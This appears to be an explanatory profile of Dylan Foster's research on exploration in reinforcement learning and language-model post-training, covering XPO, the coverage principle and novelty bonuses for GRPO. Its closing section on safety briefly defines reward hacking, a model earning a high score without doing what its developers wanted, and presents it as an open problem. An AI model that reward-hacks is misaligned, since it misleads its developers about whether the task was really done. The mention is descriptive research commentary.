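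They regard the theory for single-step decisions as essentially complete. For multi-step decisions, a large gap remains between what can be learned with little data and what can be learned with little computation. SquareCB gets predictions from the regression method and then does a little arithmetic for each action. E2D has to solve a game over all models in every round, and its regret bound doesn't guarantee that a computer can do so in reasonable time. In some reinforcement-learning problems, a learner needs only a modest amount of data, but no efficient algorithm exists under standard assumptions about computation.

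Foster and Rakhlin concede that exploration methods with proven guarantees are not yet dependable in practical reinforcement learning. They also note that every positive result for large problems depends on delicate assumptions, which researchers have worked out one paper at a time. They suggest that learning to act from scratch may be too hard, and that progress may require a learner that already knows a good deal about its task, such as a pre-trained model.

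## The turn to language-model post-training

Foster's publications moved quickly towards language models. In ML Anthology's list of his papers, most of those from 2024 are still about classical RL and bandits. Six of the seven from 2025 concern language models or next-token prediction, as do all three from 2026, which appeared at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. Many of the language-model papers address a question Foster posed on Bluesky in March 2025, whether RL can discover "truly new behaviors not already present in the base model".

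### Language models as bandit players

One of the first of these studies, *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (2024), by Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues including Foster, involved no training. The researchers described a bandit problem to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 entirely in the prompt. The model chose among five buttons in each round, usually for 100 rounds. One button gave a reward 60% of the time and each of the others 40%. The researchers varied the wording, the way the prompt presented past results, the randomness of the output, and whether the model reasoned step by step before choosing.

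Most versions failed by giving up on the best button too early, much as the café owner gave up on chai. In a longer test of 500 rounds, GPT-4 with the basic prompt abandoned the best button early and never went back to it in more than 60% of runs. A few versions made the opposite mistake and kept pressing all five buttons about equally often. The only version that succeeded in the main tests was GPT-4 with a hint to explore, a reminder to reason step by step, and each button's average payout in place of the raw history. In 3% of its 200-round runs, it never pressed the best button in the second half. The same thing happened in 12% of runs when the prompt gave the raw history, and in 47% for a simple algorithm that always picks the button with the best record.

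Krishnamurthy and colleagues pointed out that a helpful summary may be hard to compute in more complex problems and suggested that models might need training to explore. The two GPT models date from June 2023, so the failure rates can't be used to judge how well 2026 models explore.

### Exploratory Preference Optimization

Two months later, Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, built exploration into RLHF itself. Their algorithm, XPO, modifies a popular method called *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which does without the separate scoring model of the standard recipe. DPO uses pairs of answers to the same question, where people preferred y₊ to y₋. It minimises the sum, over all pairs, of

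−log σ( β·log[π(y₊)/π_ref(y₊)] − β·log[π(y₋)/π_ref(y₋)] )

Here π(y) is the probability that the model being trained gives answer y, π_ref(y) is the probability under the model it started from, and σ turns a score into a probability, as in logistic regression. The number β sets how strongly training keeps the model near its starting point. At the start both ratios are 1, and the penalty for each pair is log 2, or about 0.69. If the model doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves the probability of the other, the penalty at β = 0.1 falls to about 0.63.

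In *online* DPO, developers repeatedly draw pairs of new answers from the current model, ask which is better, and retrain. A new kind of answer therefore appears only by chance. Xie and colleagues proved that this method can fail even when there are just two possible answers. If the starting model very rarely gives the better one, online DPO has a fixed chance of still being well short of the best result after ½·e^(1/(8β)) rounds. That is about 134,000 rounds at β = 0.01 and 36 billion at β = 0.005. Small values of β matter because they let the model move far from where it started.

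XPO adds one term to the DPO loss:

α × Σ log π(ỹ)

The sum runs over answers ỹ drawn from the starting model, and α sets the term's weight. Since training minimises the loss, the new term lowers the probability of answers that the starting model tends to give, which leaves more probability for other answers.

This is a form of optimism, the principle behind UCB. For the ideal model, β·log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] equals the reward of y minus V, where V is the best value achievable on that question after subtracting the penalty for moving away from the starting model. People's comparisons reveal differences in reward between answers, but not V. A model that makes familiar answers less likely is behaving as though V were higher and better, untried answers existed. Either it finds such answers or the next comparisons correct it. XPO also draws one answer in each pair from the current model and the other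 from the starting model, because drawing both from the current model can prevent it from exploring enough.

To come within ε of the best achievable result, XPO needs a number of comparisons of order

C·log|Π| / ε²

where |Π| is the number of candidate models and C is coverability, from Foster's earlier work on RL, applied to whole answers. This leaves out logarithms and factors that depend on the range of the rewards. The bound holds even if the starting model almost never gives good answers. In the example with two answers, C is at most 2 however small β is, so the exponential wait disappears.

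The guarantee covers the number of comparisons but not computing time. The added term makes the loss non-convex, and Xie and colleagues expect it to become harder to minimise as β shrinks, which is when exploration is most useful. C may also be very large if the candidate models can produce very different long answers. In a proof-of-concept experiment, XPO matched versions of DPO with passive or heuristic exploration while using significantly less preference data. Two other groups proposed similar bonuses at almost the same time and also found benefits.

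### What the base model makes possible

XPO's guarantee concerns what a learner can achieve despite a poor starting model. In much of his later work, Foster studies what a good starting model makes possible. With Audrey Huang, Adam Block and others, he wrote *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (ICLR 2025), about *sharpening*, which means making a model more likely to give good answers it can already produce. Much of the same group also wrote *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (ICML 2025), about whether there are better ways to use extra answers than *best-of-N*, which means drawing N answers and keeping the one with the highest score. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (ICLR 2026), with Dhruv Rohatgi and others, is about guiding a model with a second system that judges unfinished answers. Because that system makes mistakes, the method lets the model backtrack.

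The fullest account of the base model's role comes from Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*. Developers usually judge pre-training by cross-entropy, the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual text. Foster and his co-authors argue that a different measure, the *coverage profile*, better predicts what later stages can do with the model:

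Cov_N = probability that π(y|x) / π̂(y|x) ≥ N

Here x is a question and y is an answer drawn from the data, π(y|x) is the probability of that answer in the data, and π̂(y|x) is the probability that the model gives it. Cov_N is the share of answers whose probability under the model is at most 1/N of their probability in the data, and lower is better.

Suppose every question has one right answer, and the data always give that answer. Model A assigns it a probability of 0.01 on every question. Model B assigns it a probability of 0.9 on 80% of questions and one in a million on the rest.

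| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 4.6 | 2.8 |
| Cov₅₀ | 1 | 0.2 |
| Questions solved with 50 samples | about 40% | 80% |
| Cov₅₀₀ | 0 | 0.2 |
| Questions solved with 500 samples | about 99% | 80% |

B has the lower cross-entropy and is the better model if we draw 50 samples per question, but A is better with 500. Cross-entropy is a single average, so it can't reflect this difference, whereas the coverage profile changes with the number of attempts. Chen and colleagues prove that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N to succeed, but only up to constant factors. This is why A can solve 40% of questions even though its Cov₅₀ is 1.

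Pre-training produces some coverage, even though coverage is not its goal, because it uses logarithmic loss. A model that assigns an example 1/N of its true probability has a loss on that example log N higher than the true distribution's. If this happened often, the true distribution would fit the training data better than the model, and training would not have produced that model.

Some gaps remain, but they can affect coverage much less than they affect cross-entropy. Suppose one answer in 200 recommends oat milk and the training set contains 100 answers. There is a 61% chance that none of them recommends it, in which case the model that best fits the data gives oat milk a probability of zero. That model's expected cross-entropy is infinite, even though it covers 199 of every 200 answers.

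The resulting bound on coverage does not depend explicitly on answer length, and part of it shrinks as N grows. By contrast, KL divergence, which is cross-entropy minus its unavoidable minimum, can grow in proportion to length. The bound applies to the model that best fits the data. A single pass of ordinary stochastic gradient descent can do worse on long answers, but for the linear models that Chen and colleagues analysed, rescaling each gradient according to its size removes this problem.

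They tested these ideas on small GPT-2-style models that had to find paths through layered graphs. In one experiment, each graph had four valid paths, and the training data used only one of them. One rule determined that path in 90% of graphs and the opposite rule determined it in the other 10%, and the model could not learn to tell the two kinds of graph apart. KL divergence fell throughout training, but coverage improved at first and then got worse as the model fit the common rule and lost the rarer one. Coverage predicted success better than KL divergence did for large N, and about equally well for small N.

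This gives developers a reason not to simply keep the saved version with the lowest loss. Chen and colleagues instead ran a tournament between saved versions, counting how often each version made a training answer at least N times less likely than another did. They kept the version whose highest count against any other was lowest, and it solved more problems than the version with the lowest KL divergence. In a second experiment, they varied the number of intermediate layers in the graphs from 8 to 24. The final KL divergence grew in proportion to path length, but coverage did not.

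Both tasks were designed to make the two measures diverge, so we cannot infer from them how often the measures diverge in real pre-training. Nobody can calculate the profile directly for ordinary text, because the true probabilities are unknown. The profile may also be too strict, since it counts whole answers, and a model can reach the right result through reasoning that rarely appears in the data. Most importantly, the proof that coverage is necessary applies to best-of-N. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that current RL methods also fail without coverage, but they say the minimum requirements for RL are unclear.

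### Rewarding novel answers

If ordinary RL depends on what the base model already does, deliberate exploration might reduce that dependence. Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, tried this with a measure of novelty taken from the model itself. For each answer they average the model's last-layer activations over all tokens and compress the result into a vector h of 512 numbers. The answer's novelty is then

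hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h, where Σ = λI + the sum of hⱼhⱼᵀ over earlier answers

This score is large when h points in a direction that earlier answers have not covered. For example, if λ = 1 and each answer is represented by two numbers, then after three answers at (1, 0), a fourth at (1, 0) scores 0.25, while one at (0, 1) scores 1.

They first used the measure without any training. The model wrote a large pool of answers, the algorithm picked the most novel ones one at a time, and the researchers counted how many they had to check before finding a correct one. For Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, this made checking over 50% more efficient than random picking on four sets of maths and coding problems. For Phi-4, it made checking three times as efficient on the hardest examples of an arithmetic puzzle called Game of 24. The weakest models gained nothing or did worse, perhaps because their activations are a poorer guide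 to which answers really differ.

In a protein design trial that used computer predictions in place of laboratory tests, the method reduced the average number of checks from 240.3 to 6.7. The model still has to generate the whole pool of candidates, so the method saves effort only in checking and is most useful when each check takes a lot of time or money.

They then added a novelty bonus to the reward during RL with GRPO, an algorithm that samples a group of answers to each question and reinforces those that score better than the rest. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct for three sets of maths problems and measured *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. Models trained with ordinary GRPO beat the base model at small k but fell below it at large k. Adding the novelty bonus let them match or beat the base model at large k, with little loss at small k.

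On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, 80 answers from this model did as well as 256 from the model trained with ordinary GRPO. Across the three sets, it matched GRPO's result for 256 answers with 3.2 to 13.4 times fewer answers. The closest competing method, which gives extra reward for correct answers that the model was unlikely to produce, needed 2.1 to 4.1 times as many answers. On AIME, that method was slightly better with fewer than 64 answers.

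### Can RL go beyond the base model?

GRPO's decline at large k is important evidence in a wider dispute. Yang Yue and colleagues reported the same pattern earlier in 2025, and Tuyls and colleagues reproduced it. If the base model can solve a problem in 256 attempts and the trained model no longer can, training has made some existing answers more frequent at the expense of others.

This is partly because model B rarely samples the right answer to its hard questions. The probability is one in a million, so 500 samples will include the right answer for only about one hard question in 2,000. GRPO has no correct answer to reinforce on the others.

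But this calculation holds the probability fixed, and training changes it. Practice on easier questions could raise the chance of solving a hard one from one in a million to one in a thousand, and ordinary sampling would then start to find the answer. The base model's success rate on a question therefore does not by itself limit RL. Tuyls and colleagues accept that careful selection of training data and some changes to the algorithm can reduce the problem. They also suggest combining exploration with *prolonged reinforcement learning*, which continues training for much longer.

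Their results show that RL need not narrow the range of problems a model can solve. The researchers also suggest that exploration may let a model go beyond sharpening and discover new behaviour. As evidence, they found that the base model assigned lower probabilities to answers from the model trained with the novelty bonus than to answers from the model trained with ordinary GRPO.

This is weaker evidence than the pass@k results, because an answer can be improbable just by being wrong or incoherent. In the tests without training, the novelty measure did not help when the pool of answers came from very random sampling, and Tuyls and colleagues suspect that incoherent answers looked novel. Matching the base model at 256 attempts also does not show that a trained model can solve problems the base model almost never solves. Testing that directly would require problems that the base model fails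 over far more attempts, such as a million. The RL experiments used only one model, with seven billion parameters, and much larger training runs may behave differently. So far, there is stronger evidence that exploration preserves variety than that it produces abilities the base model almost completely lacked.

### Public statements on safety

Foster has said little in public about AI safety. In October 2026 he asked how to train agents that are "safe by design" and how to verify that they are. A few remarks in his joint papers touch on the subject. Xie and colleagues mention that the choice of β, which controls how far a model may move from its starting point, matters for safety and reliability. Tuyls and colleagues leave open how to encourage exploration on tasks whose results can't be reliably checked while limiting *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score without doing what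 its developers wanted. The posts on Foster's Bluesky feed from March to October 2025 are about papers, talks, workshops and jobs, and contain no opinions on AI risk or regulation.
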